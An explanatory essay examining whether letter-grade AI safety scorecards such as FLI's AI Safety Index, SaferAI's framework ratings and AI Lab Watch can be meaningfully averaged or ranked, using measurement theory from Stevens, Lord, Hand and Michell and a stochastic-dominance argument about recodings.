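# Whether ordinal safety ratings of AI developers can be averaged or ranked

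## How AI developers are graded and what a combined score assumes

AI safety scorecards are published ratings of how well the companies that build advanced AI models find and limit the dangers of what they build. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the fourth edition of its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index*. Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence that FLI had sorted under 37 headings. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3. OpenAI was second with 2.28 and Google DeepMind third with 2.01, while the panel failed three developers: Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI.

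A score of 2.66 is an average of letter grades given by experts. Letter grades are ordinal ratings. Everyone agrees that a B is better than a C, but nobody has established by how much, and an average depends on the size of that gap. People outside the field have begun to use the results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the index to business buyers as a benchmark of how their vendors govern themselves. So it matters whether the arithmetic that turns the experts' letters into the published ranking is sound, and under what conditions.

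### From evidence to letter in the AI Safety Index

FLI's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026: research papers, benchmark results, press reports, the documents that developers publish with their models, and answers to a 35-question survey that five of the nine developers returned. They arranged it under the 37 headings that FLI calls indicators, which are usually called items in testing. The items fall into six domains. Risk Assessment, for example, has six items, one of which covers whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities before release.

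For that item, a rater (one of the seven experts) gets a definition, a short argument for why it matters, extracts from the relevant laws, and a table with a column for each developer. In the row on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's entry for its model Claude Opus 4.7 is dozens of lines long and includes details such as the nine biologists and two chemists who probed the model. DeepSeek's entry is only "Not Mentioned".

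After reading all six items, each rater gives a developer a single letter grade for the whole domain. Raters don't score the items separately, and FLI prescribes no weights for them. The panel's comments on Anthropic include praise for strong tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or pursue hidden aims, and criticism for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Two raters could agree on both points and still give different grades because one cares more about the quality of the tests and the other about outside checks. FLI's grading sheets do tie the letters to absolute standards of performance, so a developer does not earn a B merely by being better than its rivals. Raters grade only the domains that match their expertise, and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential.

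After that the process is arithmetic. FLI turns each letter into a number with the American grade point system, in which A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. Such a rule for giving each category a number is a coding. FLI averages the raters' numbers within each domain, averages the six domain scores with equal weight, and turns the result back into a letter. For Anthropic the published domain letters and their values are these:

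| Domain | Items | Letter | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

The six values average 2.55, but FLI published 2.66. FLI probably averaged the unrounded domain scores and rounded them down only to print the letters. All nine developers have a published score higher than the average of their six letters. Averaging unrounded scores would also explain how FLI can name OpenAI the leader in Risk Assessment, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+.

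Converting the final score back into a letter requires another choice. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+, but the summary table gives it a C+. All nine overall letters in the table fit a rule of rounding down, where a developer gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter instead, Anthropic would get a B-, xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) would move up from F to D-, and only Mistral would get an F. The C+ ceiling in eWeek's headline is therefore partly a result of rounding. FLI did not follow the rule throughout, since OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the table but a C+ in the running text.

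The coding sets twelve distances between neighbouring grades. Eleven are 0.3 or 0.4, but the distance from F to D- is 0.7, so a developer that moves from F to D- in one domain gains more than twice as much as one that moves from C to C+. The larger gap comes from American school grading conventions, not from a view about AI risk. The web edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a coarser coding, with A at 4.0, B at 3.0, C at 2.0, D at 1.0 and F at 0, and no values for plus and minus grades. Readers cannot determine from the published scores which description is more exact, but the plus and minus grades in the table fit only the finer one.

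### Other scorecards

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, gives far more detailed ratings of a narrower subject, the safety framework. This is the policy in which a developer sets out how it will find, assess and limit severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, which makes 780 separate judgments. Each judgment takes one of seven values (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%), and each value is defined in words. A framework scores 10% if it barely acknowledges the matter, 25% if it addresses it partially, 50% if it addresses it moderately and with "decent information", and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard.

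The scores are then combined in several weighted layers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a July 2025 grading sheet built on SaferAI's criteria, shows how this works. Three of its criteria cover whether a developer's framework defines its risk tolerance, the largest risk it is prepared to accept, in words, partly in numbers, and fully in numbers. Anthropic scored 25, 0 and 0, which averages to 8%. That average counts for 80% of its group's score. The other 20% is for how the developer decides on its tolerance, where Anthropic scored 0, so the group score is 7%. The group makes up 35% of the risk analysis and evaluation dimension, which makes up a quarter of the total.

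The criterion on defining tolerance in words works out to about 2.3% of a developer's overall score. Raising Anthropic from 25 to 50 on it would add about 0.6 percentage points to the total, as would raising it from 50 to 75, while going from 0 to 10 would add only 0.2. Stelling and colleagues explain the uneven spacing by saying that telling absence from minimal presence takes more precision than telling apart the middle levels. That reason concerns what a rater can distinguish, and it does not establish that going from "partially" to "moderately" addressed is worth two and a half times as much as mentioning the matter for the first time, which is how the averages weight the two steps.

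SaferAI's method differs from FLI's in two more ways. First, for some criteria that a developer can meet in different ways, the raters take the higher of two scores, so a framework that provides for rigorous external evaluation can get full marks without rigorous internal evaluation. Second, SaferAI does not average scores across raters. One researcher drafted the scores for three of the four dimensions and another drafted those for governance. Two others checked everything for consistency, and the group revised the scores until little disagreement remained. SaferAI published the agreed scores with its reasons and supporting quotations, so readers can dispute any of the 780 judgments individually. The overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

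Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch alone and kept it up to date until September 2025. In the July 2025 version, he scored seven developers in seven categories and gave each category a weight, from 27% for risk assessment down to 6% for planning. The weights reflect both how much a category matters for safety and how much outsiders can learn about it. Anthropic's total of 27% is the sum of its seven category scores, each multiplied by the category's weight. More than three quarters of that total comes from risk assessment (44% times 0.27) and boosting safety research (68% times 0.14). Anthropic scored 3% in the category with the second-largest weight, which covers preparation for models that fake good behaviour to gain power, and this adds well under one point to its total.

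Stein-Perlman doubted these figures from the start. He told visitors to the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were largely judgment calls. When he announced the scorecard in Stein-Perlman (2025), *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. A commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, that he knew of no better substitute, and that more cautious designs would fail to convey real information. One of the site's designers, who posts as habryka, made a more modest defense, saying that the numbers sort a huge amount of prose and direct readers to the places where developers differ most.

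These two defences require different things of the numbers. For habryka's purpose, a percentage is a rough guide, and it hardly matters whether 40% is twice 20%. A weighted total needs more than a rough guide. Another commenter, Anders Lindström, called it silly to give a score based on guesswork, and when others disagreed, he asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% means. Three months later, nobody in the thread had answered. His question is a good one because the possible answers conflict. A score of 37% could be the share of recommended actions that a developer has taken, the share of the risk that those actions remove, or a position between negligence and adequacy. SaferAI can answer the question for a single criterion because it defines seven levels, but it has no definition for an overall score of 34%, which is an average over many criteria and matches none of those levels.

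Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, avoids part of the difficulty by scoring developers on yes/no questions about what they disclose and adding up the yeses. The total is a count, so a developer with 40 points has met twice as many of the conditions as one with 20. It may not be twice as transparent, though, since one disclosure may be worth more to the public than five others. By contrast, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in 2024 that raters grade safety frameworks from A to F on seven broad criteria, such as robustness. Stelling and colleagues note that the three did not apply their rubric to any developer, so they produced no grades that could be averaged.

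An April 2026 assessment from UC Berkeley compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against a set of high-priority risk management practices. eWeek reported the result in words rather than as a score, saying the four showed "varying levels of alignment" with those practices.

The newest scorecards rate models, unlike the ones above, which rate companies. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines five tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). A day later, Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on a tracker from the security startup Gray Swan that compares how models behave when they act as autonomous agents. Automated tests of this kind produce frequencies, and the differences between frequencies are meaningful. A model that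 misbehaves in eight runs out of a hundred does so twice as often as one that misbehaves in four. Combining five frequencies into a single index still requires someone to decide how much each should count.

The scorecards also share material. For its Safety Frameworks domain, FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but FLI's own panel assigns the grades. For Existential Safety, FLI uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. When two scorecards agree, some of the agreement may come from this shared material.

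### Nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The conclusions we can draw from a number depend on how much of it is real information and how much is convention. Measurement theory distinguishes four types of scale.

On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names. A city could swap the numbers of bus lines 20 and 40, and passengers would lose nothing once the signs had changed.

An ordinal scale adds an order to its categories. A restaurant that marks its dishes mild, medium and hot tells guests which dishes are hotter. It could code the three labels as 1, 2 and 3, or equally well as 1, 2 and 10. Any change of numbers that keeps hotter dishes above milder ones is an order-preserving recoding, and on an ordinal scale every such recoding is as good as the original.

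On an interval scale, the differences between values are meaningful as well as their order. Temperature is the standard example. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. Conversion does not preserve ratios, because each scale sets its zero by convention, so 68 is not twice 50 although 20 is twice 10.

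A ratio scale has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one amount is twice another. A four-kilogram bag weighs twice as much as a two-kilogram bag, whether the weights are measured in kilograms or pounds.

Letter grades for safety are ordinal. Averaging them treats them as interval data, because a gain at one point on the scale can cancel a loss of the same size at another. For example, one hypothetical developer might get an A and a D in two domains, while another gets a B and a C. If A is 4, B is 3, C is 2 and D is 1, both average 2.5. If A is 5 instead, the first developer leads by 3.0 to 2.5. If A stays at 4 but D is 0.5, the second leads by 2.5 to 2.25. The raters' judgments and the order of the letters are the same in all three codings, so which developer leads depends on distances between grades that the raters never stated.

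Some claims about scorecards go further and assume a ratio scale. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer would score 51% if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 developers on every criterion. They describe this as almost triple the median of 18%. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison holds for the frameworks themselves only if 0% means a true absence of risk management and equal steps in the score mean equal amounts of it. The criterion-by-criterion record is enough to support the looser conclusion that developers could improve a great deal by copying each other.

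Anyone who publishes an average of grades assumes something about the distances between them, usually without saying so. This doesn't prove that averaging is a mistake. Raters may well use letters as if they were evenly spaced, and psychologists and statisticians have disputed for decades whether the type of scale should determine which statistics to use at all.

### Raters, domains, ranks and editions

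A combined score like FLI's brings several operations together, and each could be sound while another fails.

The first step is to average the experts' grades within each domain. A B from one expert and a D from another produce the same mean as two Cs, so the domain grade does not show whether the panel agreed, and outsiders cannot check because FLI does not publish the individual grades. The average also reflects rater severity, the tendency of some people to grade more harshly than others on the same evidence. If one group of raters grades all nine developers in a domain, a harsh member lowers all their grades by roughly the same amount and their order changes little. Severity affects comparisons between domains more, because different raters grade different domains. FLI reports that Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities,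 is the weakest domain across the industry. Six of the nine developers have an F there, so the finding may well be right, but the size of the gap could partly reflect who graded that domain.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also cautioned that FLI has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel share those concerns. A uniformly harsh panel would lower every developer's grade, which would affect the claim that no developer deserves better than a C+ more than the question of which developer ranks first. But the order could also change if the shared concern leads raters to give some items more weight than another panel would.

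Averaging over domains raises a separate issue, which would remain even if every rater agreed and the distances between grades were known. An average is a compensatory rule, under which a high grade in one domain makes up for a low one in another. Anthropic's B+ in Information Sharing and its D+ in Existential Safety average to 2.3, exactly a C+. In effect, publishing the instructions that steer its models partly offsets the lack of a credible plan to control stronger ones. Someone who cares about catastrophe above all may hold that no amount of information sharing can make up for that lack.

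Weighting the domains equally is also a choice, and it gives the items unequal weights. If raters counted the items within a domain equally, each of the four in Existential Safety would determine about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing less than 2%. One of those ten is whether the developer answered FLI's survey. Stein-Perlman's weights, which run from 6 to 27%, are more deliberate but no better grounded in measurement, because how much each part of safety should count is a judgment about what matters.

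Ranking developers by their total scores discards the distances between them. In the July 2026 index, Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) hold consecutive places, although the first gap is 0.44 and the second is 0.01. A different panel, a different coding or a slightly different set of items could easily reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but readers can't see this from the ranks alone. Although a ranking reports only an order, it depends on the same assumptions as the averages because it is derived from them.

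Comparing scores across editions also requires that the grading method stay the same. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, while OpenAI rose from 2.10 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01. FLI keeps its items largely stable so that readers can follow such changes. However, the 2026 edition has a new panel member and two items that were not in the previous edition, on serious incidents and military uses of AI, both in Current Harms. OpenAI's trend also depends on the rounding described above. The summary table gives it a C, down from a C+ in December 2025, but the running text gives it a C+, which would mean no change.

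Raters can come to expect more even when the items they grade stay the same. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) credited xAI and Z.ai with sharing more about how they assess risks. Seven months later, xAI has a D- in Risk Assessment and Z.ai has an F. The grades alone don't show whether the two companies disclosed less, whether they released stronger models without better tests, or whether the panel raised its standard. The evidence sheets help somewhat, since they record that Z.ai gave no details of its biological and chemical evaluations for its latest model.

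SaferAI's criteria have also changed. In the July 2025 grading sheet, the criterion on defining risk tolerance in words calls for a definition covering "most" risks, while in the paper by Stelling and colleagues it calls for one covering all risks. Scores for risk analysis and evaluation fell between the two for all five developers that appear in both, for example from 36% to 27% at Meta and from 31% to 21% at xAI. Some developers had also rewritten their frameworks in the meantime, and xAI had removed specific thresholds that its draft contained. To separate a weaker framework from a stricter test, a reader has to compare the wording of the individual criteria.

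## Does measurement theory permit averaging grades?

Measurement theory is the study of when numbers can represent the properties of things. Measurement theorists can determine exactly whether one developer's average would still be higher than another's if FLI had chosen different numbers for the letters. They don't agree on whether FLI may average the letters at all, because they have disputed for eighty years what a number like 2.66 describes.

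### Stevens's rule

The dispute began over whether human sensations, such as loudness, can be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide this in 1932, and its 19 members were still divided in 1940. One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its cause is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add two sensations. Stevens (1946), a psychologist whose own loudness scale the committee had argued over, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* with a much broader definition. He counted any assignment of numerals to objects by a consistent rule as measurement, and argued that what matters is which type of scale the rule produces.

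"On the Theory of Scales of Measurement" (Stevens, 1946) introduced the nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. Stevens distinguished them by how their values can be recoded. Values on an ordinal scale can be recoded in any way that keeps their order, while those on an interval scale can only have their unit and zero point changed. He considered a statistic appropriate for a scale if it stays valid under every recoding allowed for that scale. The median meets this test on an ordinal scale because the middle case in an ordered list stays in the middle after recoding. The mean does not, and Stevens listed it only for interval and ratio scales.

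Later writers applied the rule to statements instead of statistics, because converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes even a valid mean, for example from 10 to 50. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, uses a definition from a 1965 paper by Adams, Fagot and Robinson, in which a statement is empirically meaningful if every allowed recoding leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. "Rome was warmer on average than Oslo" is meaningful by this definition because changing the units doesn't affect whether it is true.

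Average grades can fail this test. Suppose developer X has a B and an F, and developer Y has two C- grades. In FLI's coding, X averages 1.5 and Y averages 1.7, so Y leads. If we instead code a B as 4.0 rather than 3.0 and raise every higher grade by one point, the letters stay in the same order, but X averages 2.0 and leads.

X beats Y exactly when the distance from C- to B is greater than the distance from F to C-. Both distances are four steps on the letter scale, so X and Y would tie if the grades were equally spaced. Y leads in FLI's coding only because FLI makes the step from F to D- larger than the others.

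The median cannot summarize two different grades, because neither is in the middle and Stevens also ruled out interpolating between the categories of an ordinal scale. Any scorecard with an even number of domains, such as FLI's six, has the same problem when the two middle grades differ.

Stevens was less strict than his reputation suggests. He conceded that most of the scales that psychologists use effectively are ordinal, and that averaging them, though "illegal", often leads to fruitful results. He thought banning the practice would probably do no good, but he urged caution in drawing conclusions, because such a mean is wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Under his rule, Anthropic's safety score of 2.66 depends on how the grades are coded as numbers, and another equally good coding would give a different score. Its middle domain grade would still be a B-, since its third-best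 and fourth-best domains both have that grade.

### When a lead survives every recoding

Some leads do not depend on the coding at all, and a short proof identifies them.

FLI's scale has 13 letter grades, numbered here as levels 0 (F) to 12 (A+). Any numerical coding of the grades fixes the 12 gaps between neighbouring letters, from g₁ (F to D-) to g₁₂ (A to A+). An order-preserving recoding can change these gaps in any way that keeps them all above zero. For each level k, Pₖ is the share of X's grades at level k or higher, and Qₖ is the same share for Y.

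With equal weights, X's mean is higher than Y's under every order-preserving recoding exactly when X stochastically dominates Y, meaning that Pₖ is at least as large as Qₖ at every level k from 1 to 12 and larger at one or more of them.

1. The number for a grade is the number for F plus all the gaps below that grade. The number for a D, for example, is the number for F plus g₁ and g₂.
2. Gap gₖ therefore enters the number of every grade at level k or higher, which is a share Pₖ of X's grades. So X's mean is the number for F plus g₁P₁ + g₂P₂ + … + g₁₂P₁₂.
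3. Y's mean has the same form. Subtract it, and the number for F cancels. The difference between the means is g₁(P₁ − Q₁) + g₂(P₂ − Q₂) + … + g₁₂(P₁₂ − Q₁₂).
4. If X dominates Y, no term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, because every gap is positive. X's mean is higher whatever the gaps are.
5. If X does not dominate Y, one possibility is that the two have the same share at every level, and then their means always tie. Otherwise there is some level m at which Qₘ is larger than Pₘ. Set all the other gaps to 1 and stretch gₘ. The other 11 terms can add at most 11 in X's favour, while the term for m counts against X by at least gₘ divided by the number of grades each developer has. With six grades each, any gₘ above 66 puts Y ahead, so X's lead does not survive every recoding.

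When two developers have the same number of grades, a reader can check for dominance without computing any shares. The reader lists each developer's grades from best to worst and compares the two lists position by position. One developer dominates the other if none of its grades is lower than the other's grade in the same position and at least one is higher. For example, a developer with grades of A, C and D dominates one with grades of B, C and F. If one developer has a B and an F and the other has two grades of C-, neither dominates.

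Hand gives half of this result in a parenthesis. He considers recodings that assign one value to grades below a cut-off and a higher value to grades above it, and notes that a group with the higher mean under every such recoding must dominate the other. He adds that the converse is false. It can fail only when the means tie, which happens when the two sets of grades are identical or when a recoding merges two categories into one. The definitions used here exclude both cases.

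The proof requires each grade to have the same value in every domain. A developer with a C in Risk Assessment and an A in Governance therefore dominates one with a B in Risk Assessment and a C in Governance, although it is worse at assessing risk. FLI's single coding and equal weights imply that this is acceptable. The proof also works for unequal weights if each share of grades is replaced with the total weight of those grades. But if each domain can have its own coding, one developer's lead over another holds under every choice of codings only if its grade is at least as high in every domain.

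The result is also hard to apply to published tables, because FLI's domain letters are themselves rounded averages of the experts' grades and so already depend on the coding. For example, a B and a D average to a C in FLI's coding, but if B were coded as 4.0 they would average 2.5, which FLI's rule of rounding down would turn into a C+. Dominance among the published letters is therefore good evidence that a lead does not depend on the coding, but proving it would require the experts' confidential grades.

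### What dominance does not support

Dominance shows which developer's average is higher, but not by how much. Suppose developer X has a B and a C, and developer Y has two Cs. X dominates, and its average is higher by half the distance from C to B. That lead is 0.5 in FLI's coding and 1.0 if a B is recoded as 4.0, and other codings can make it any positive number.

Ratios of averages also depend on the numbers used to code the grades. X's average of 2.5 is 1.25 times Y's average of 2.0, but adding ten to every code lowers the ratio to 1.04.

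Comparing companies' progress requires even stronger assumptions. In FLI's index, OpenAI's score rose by 0.18 points in a year and Google DeepMind's by 0.25. Even if each company's new grades dominated its old ones, it would not follow that Google DeepMind had improved more. The two gains lie on different parts of the scale, so comparing them requires a unit that stays the same size across the whole scale. Treating an average as an amount, such as 2.66 units of safety, also requires such a unit.

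Under this test, an absurd coding, with one gap 67 times as large as all the others, can overturn a lead, so some people will find the test too harsh. Hand accepts that a researcher may rule out unreasonable codings and ask only whether a conclusion holds under the rest. He cites the statisticians Robert Abelson and John Tukey, who observed in 1959 that people who don't know the exact distances between categories usually know more than their order. In one clinical trial Hand worked on, patients' responses fell into four categories, from none to severe. A researcher can explore every coding of such data by fixing the end categories at 0 and 1 and moving the two middle ones between them.

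The sum in step 3 lets us do this for grades. U is the total of the positive differences Pₖ − Qₖ, and D is the total of the negative ones with the minus sign dropped. X leads under every coding in which the largest gap is less than U/D times the smallest. A developer with A, B and D has U = 3 and D = 1 against one with three Cs. It therefore leads unless some gap is at least three times as large as another, and in FLI's coding the largest gap is only 2.3 times the smallest. For the B and F against two grades of C-, U and D are equal, so even slight unevenness in the gaps decides the order. Someone still has to judge how uneven the gaps between grades could reasonably be, but that judgment is much easier to state and dispute than 12 exact distances.

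### Lord's football numbers

The best-known attack on Stevens's rule is a humorous story. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, Lord (1953) describes a professor who teaches his students never to average test scores, because the scores are only ordinal, but secretly averages them himself. His guilt leads to a breakdown, and he retires. Frederic Lord worked for the Educational Testing Service, and test scores were his real subject. A year earlier, in the memorandum *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) had called the case against such statistics a popular "libel".

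As a retirement present, the university in the story lets the professor sell cloth numbers for football shirts. The numbers only tell players apart, so they are nominal. He lists his stock of 100 quadrillion two-digit numbers, shuffles it for two weeks and loads it into a vending machine. The sophomores buy theirs first. The freshmen buy 1,600 the next week, then complain that their numbers are too low and that the sophomores are laughing at them. The professor has also heard that somebody tampered with the machine.

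He consults a statistician, who averages the whole stock of numbers. The mean is 54.3 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 16.0. The freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3, which is 4.0 lower, or a quarter of a standard deviation. The statistician multiplies that quarter by 40, the square root of the sample size of 1,600, and gets 10. The probability that a random sample gives a result larger than c is below 1/c², according to Tchebycheff's inequality, which holds for populations of any shape. Chance would therefore produce a gap like the freshmen's less than once in a hundred times.

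The professor keeps objecting that you can't add or divide football numbers. The statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from" and invites him to test the conclusion by drawing more samples. Of the more than a billion drawn so far, only two have had a mean as far from 54.3 as the freshmen's.

So arithmetic that Stevens's rule forbids leads to a correct and useful conclusion, and opponents of the rule have cited the story ever since. Gaito (1980), in *Measurement Scales and Statistics*, complained that textbooks kept reviving a doctrine that statisticians had already shown to be a fallacy. Townsend and Ashby answered him in 1984, and Gaito (1986) named them as the new champions of Stevens's side. They replied to the football story that anyone can do arithmetic with nominal numbers, but the results refer to nothing in the world. They also held that a statement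 is either meaningful or meaningless. If safety grades are only ordinal, then on this view "Anthropic's safety score is 2.66" has no meaning as a claim about safety, even if the raters imagined the grades as evenly spaced.

That reply doesn't explain how the freshmen learned a fact about the world. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) do, in *A reanalysis of Lord’s statistical treatment of football numbers*. Lord's argument works only if the numbers are nominal with respect to the question asked. They are nominal as labels for players, but the freshmen asked whether the machine was biased toward low numbers. That bias comes in degrees, because a prankster can replace a few high numbers or many.

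Zand Scholten and Borsboom then show that the degrees form an interval scale. They combine two machines by drawing from each in turn, so machines with means of 50 and 60 give a combination with a mean of 55. This operation satisfies a known set of axioms, under which any two numerical representations differ only in their unit and zero. The mean is therefore a proper measure of the machine's bias, and the statistician obeyed Stevens's rule without knowing it. Lord was more moderate than his admirers. Zand Scholten and Borsboom report that in a 1954 follow-up he advised people who want an unambiguous conclusion about an ordinal property to use methods that don't depend on the coding. When they checked, they found only three citations of the follow-up.

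For a scorecard, this means that an average describes the grades collected. If FLI pooled the coded grades of two panels of equal size, the new mean would lie halfway between the old ones, as it does for the vending machines. Read this way, 2.66 describes the grades that FLI collected for Anthropic, and a statistician could use such averages to test whether one panel was harsher than another. The average does not describe Anthropic's safety, just as the average football number did not describe the players. The comparison also makes the scorecard look somewhat better than it should, because the freshmen bought numerals and cared about them as numbers, whereas FLI's experts gave letter grades, which had no mean until FLI chose a coding.

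Stevens later made the same point by asking whether, when we average the numerals on players' shirts, we are trying to say something about the players (quoted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*).

### Whether the scale depends on the question

A reader could draw a more radical lesson from the football story, that data have no scale type of their own. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue for this with a raffle at a statisticians' reception. The organisers handed out tickets in order of arrival, starting with 1, and drew number 126. One guest checked whether it matched her ticket, which treats 126 as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. Another guest, who held ticket 56, used only the order to see that he had arrived too early to win. With data on how fast people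 had arrived, he could have used the difference of 70 tickets to estimate how much longer he should have waited.

Velleman and Wilkinson also object to the all-or-none view of Townsend and Ashby because scientific measurements always contain some error. John Tukey had pointed out that an instrument with a slight calibration error that varies along its range does not yield a true interval scale. Treating its readings as merely ordinal would discard most of the information in them. The psychologist Louis Guttman similarly criticized rules about which arithmetic is permitted. He wanted researchers to state a loss function, which specifies how serious each kind of error would be, and to choose their arithmetic based on it.

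So 2.66 is harmless as a starting point. A company deciding which AI vendor's safety documents to read first can use an average, because a wrong order would waste only an hour. But Velleman and Wilkinson say that an analyst who has reached a conclusion should ask what scale it requires and whether the data can reasonably be expected to have that scale. In the raffle, the stronger readings of 126 were legitimate because the guests knew how the organisers had issued the tickets. Scorecards offer no comparable information about the distances between grades. FLI's standards of performance support the order of the letters, but they don't establish that the step from C to B equals the step from B to A.

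Hand accepts much of this for exploring data but rejects it for testing claims. In one of his examples, two cars cover 60 miles at 20 and 60 miles per hour, while two others both cover it at 36. The first pair has the higher average speed, 40 against 36, but also the longer average journey, two hours against an hour and forty minutes. Both averages are correct because speed and duration are different quantities, and a researcher who cares about one of them should average that one. But a researcher who would accept either as a sign of some vaguer "performance" has only ordinal information about performance and should trust only conclusions that hold for both. Researchers who use safety grades are usually in this second position. A numerical coding of the grades might reflect how much good practice a developer has adopted or how much risk it has left in place, and the two could easily rank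 developers differently.

### A score defined by its procedure

Hand argues that much of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish two theories of measurement. In the representational theory, numbers represent relations among the objects being measured. If raters can establish only which developer is better, any numbers in the right order represent the facts equally well, so a claim must hold whichever set is used. In the operational theory, the measurement procedure defines the attribute, so there are no alternative numbers against which to test a claim.

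Hand illustrates the difference with ten rocks, numbered from 1 to 10 by hardness according to which scratches which. Any new rock gets the number of the softest of the ten that is harder than it. A representationalist will not average these numbers, since the scratch tests established only an order. An operationalist will average them, because anyone with the same ten rocks can repeat the procedure and its averages might predict how other batches of rock will turn out.

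For a representationalist, 2.66 has only the meaning that the order of the grades supports. An operationalist takes "Anthropic's safety score is 2.66" to mean that FLI's July 2026 procedure produced that number for Anthropic, which is true whatever the distances between the grades.

The operational reading, however, needs an exact procedure, because Hand says that anything arbitrary in the procedure makes the results ambiguous. FLI leaves the weighting of items to its raters and has published two different codings, so another panel could not repeat the procedure with any confidence. Any change to the procedure also changes the attribute being measured. Since FLI's panel and items changed between 2025 and 2026, a strict operationalist would say that Anthropic's scores for those years measure two different things.

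The last drawback of an operational score is that its value depends on what it predicts. Hand defends such measures where they yield effective predictions or give people a shared convention for discussion. He quotes the measurement theorist Reinhard Niederée, who thought the approach suited bureaucrats who "just want to establish plausible formal decision rules" but usually begged the question in science. A purchasing department that rejects vendors rated below 2.0 would fit that description. Hand also warns that using a well-defined proxy for control can distort the original aim, and gives school league tables as an example.

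### Whether safety is a quantity

Stevens and his critics mostly argue about numbers, while the psychologist Joel Michell asks about the attribute the numbers are meant to measure. Michell defends an older theory of measurement, which Hand calls classical. On this theory, to measure an attribute is to discover how much of it there is, which is possible only if the attribute comes in amounts. Michell (1997) calls such attributes quantities. For example, two lengths stand in a ratio that a real number can express, whether or not anyone measures them.

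Being ordered is not enough to make an attribute a quantity. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, sets out the difference in axioms. An attribute is ordered if its levels meet three conditions:

- if a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c;
- if a is greater than b, then b is not greater than a;
- of any two different levels, one is greater.

The levels of a quantity must also add as lengths do, so that the order of adding doesn't change the sum. Whenever one level is greater than another, some third level must equal the difference between them.

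Michell compares ratios to show how much addition contributes beyond order. Suppose a is greater than c. If b is smaller than d, we can tell from the order alone that the ratio of a to b is greater than the ratio of c to d. If b is greater than d, we can't tell from the order which ratio is greater. For example, if a is 6, b is 3, c is 5 and d is 2, the first ratio is 2 and the second is 2.5. Changing a to 10 keeps the four levels in the same order but makes the first ratio greater. Michell shows that there are equally many comparisons of each kind, and concludes that order is half of quantity and addition the other half.

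Michell complains that psychometricians, who build mental tests, assume that abilities and attitudes are quantities without testing the assumption, and hardly notice making it. He calls this pathological science. His *Thorndike's Credo* (2020) traces the habit to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's maxim that whatever exists "exists in some amount and can be measured". *Why psychometrics is not pathological* replies that the charge may fit older test theory but mostly does not apply to models that treat answers as probabilistic. The later discussion of statistical models of grading considers whether such models can turn ordered grades into interval measurements.

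Michell first wants a theory of what the amounts consist of. For a mental test, it would explain what makes one problem require exactly twice the ability of another. For a scorecard, it would have to explain what makes the move from a C to a B in governance as large as the move from a D to a C. No scorecard has provided such a theory. Until somebody provides one, Michell would say that we don't know whether Anthropic has an amount of safety that 2.66 could measure.

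It is also doubtful that overall safety meets his third condition for order. One developer might test its models thoroughly but guard them badly against theft, while another does the reverse. Fully informed experts might decline to call either one safer and still deny that they are equally safe. Overall safety would then not even be ordered, and a single score would impose an order on it. The problem is less serious within one narrow item, where "more thorough testing" has a clearer meaning.

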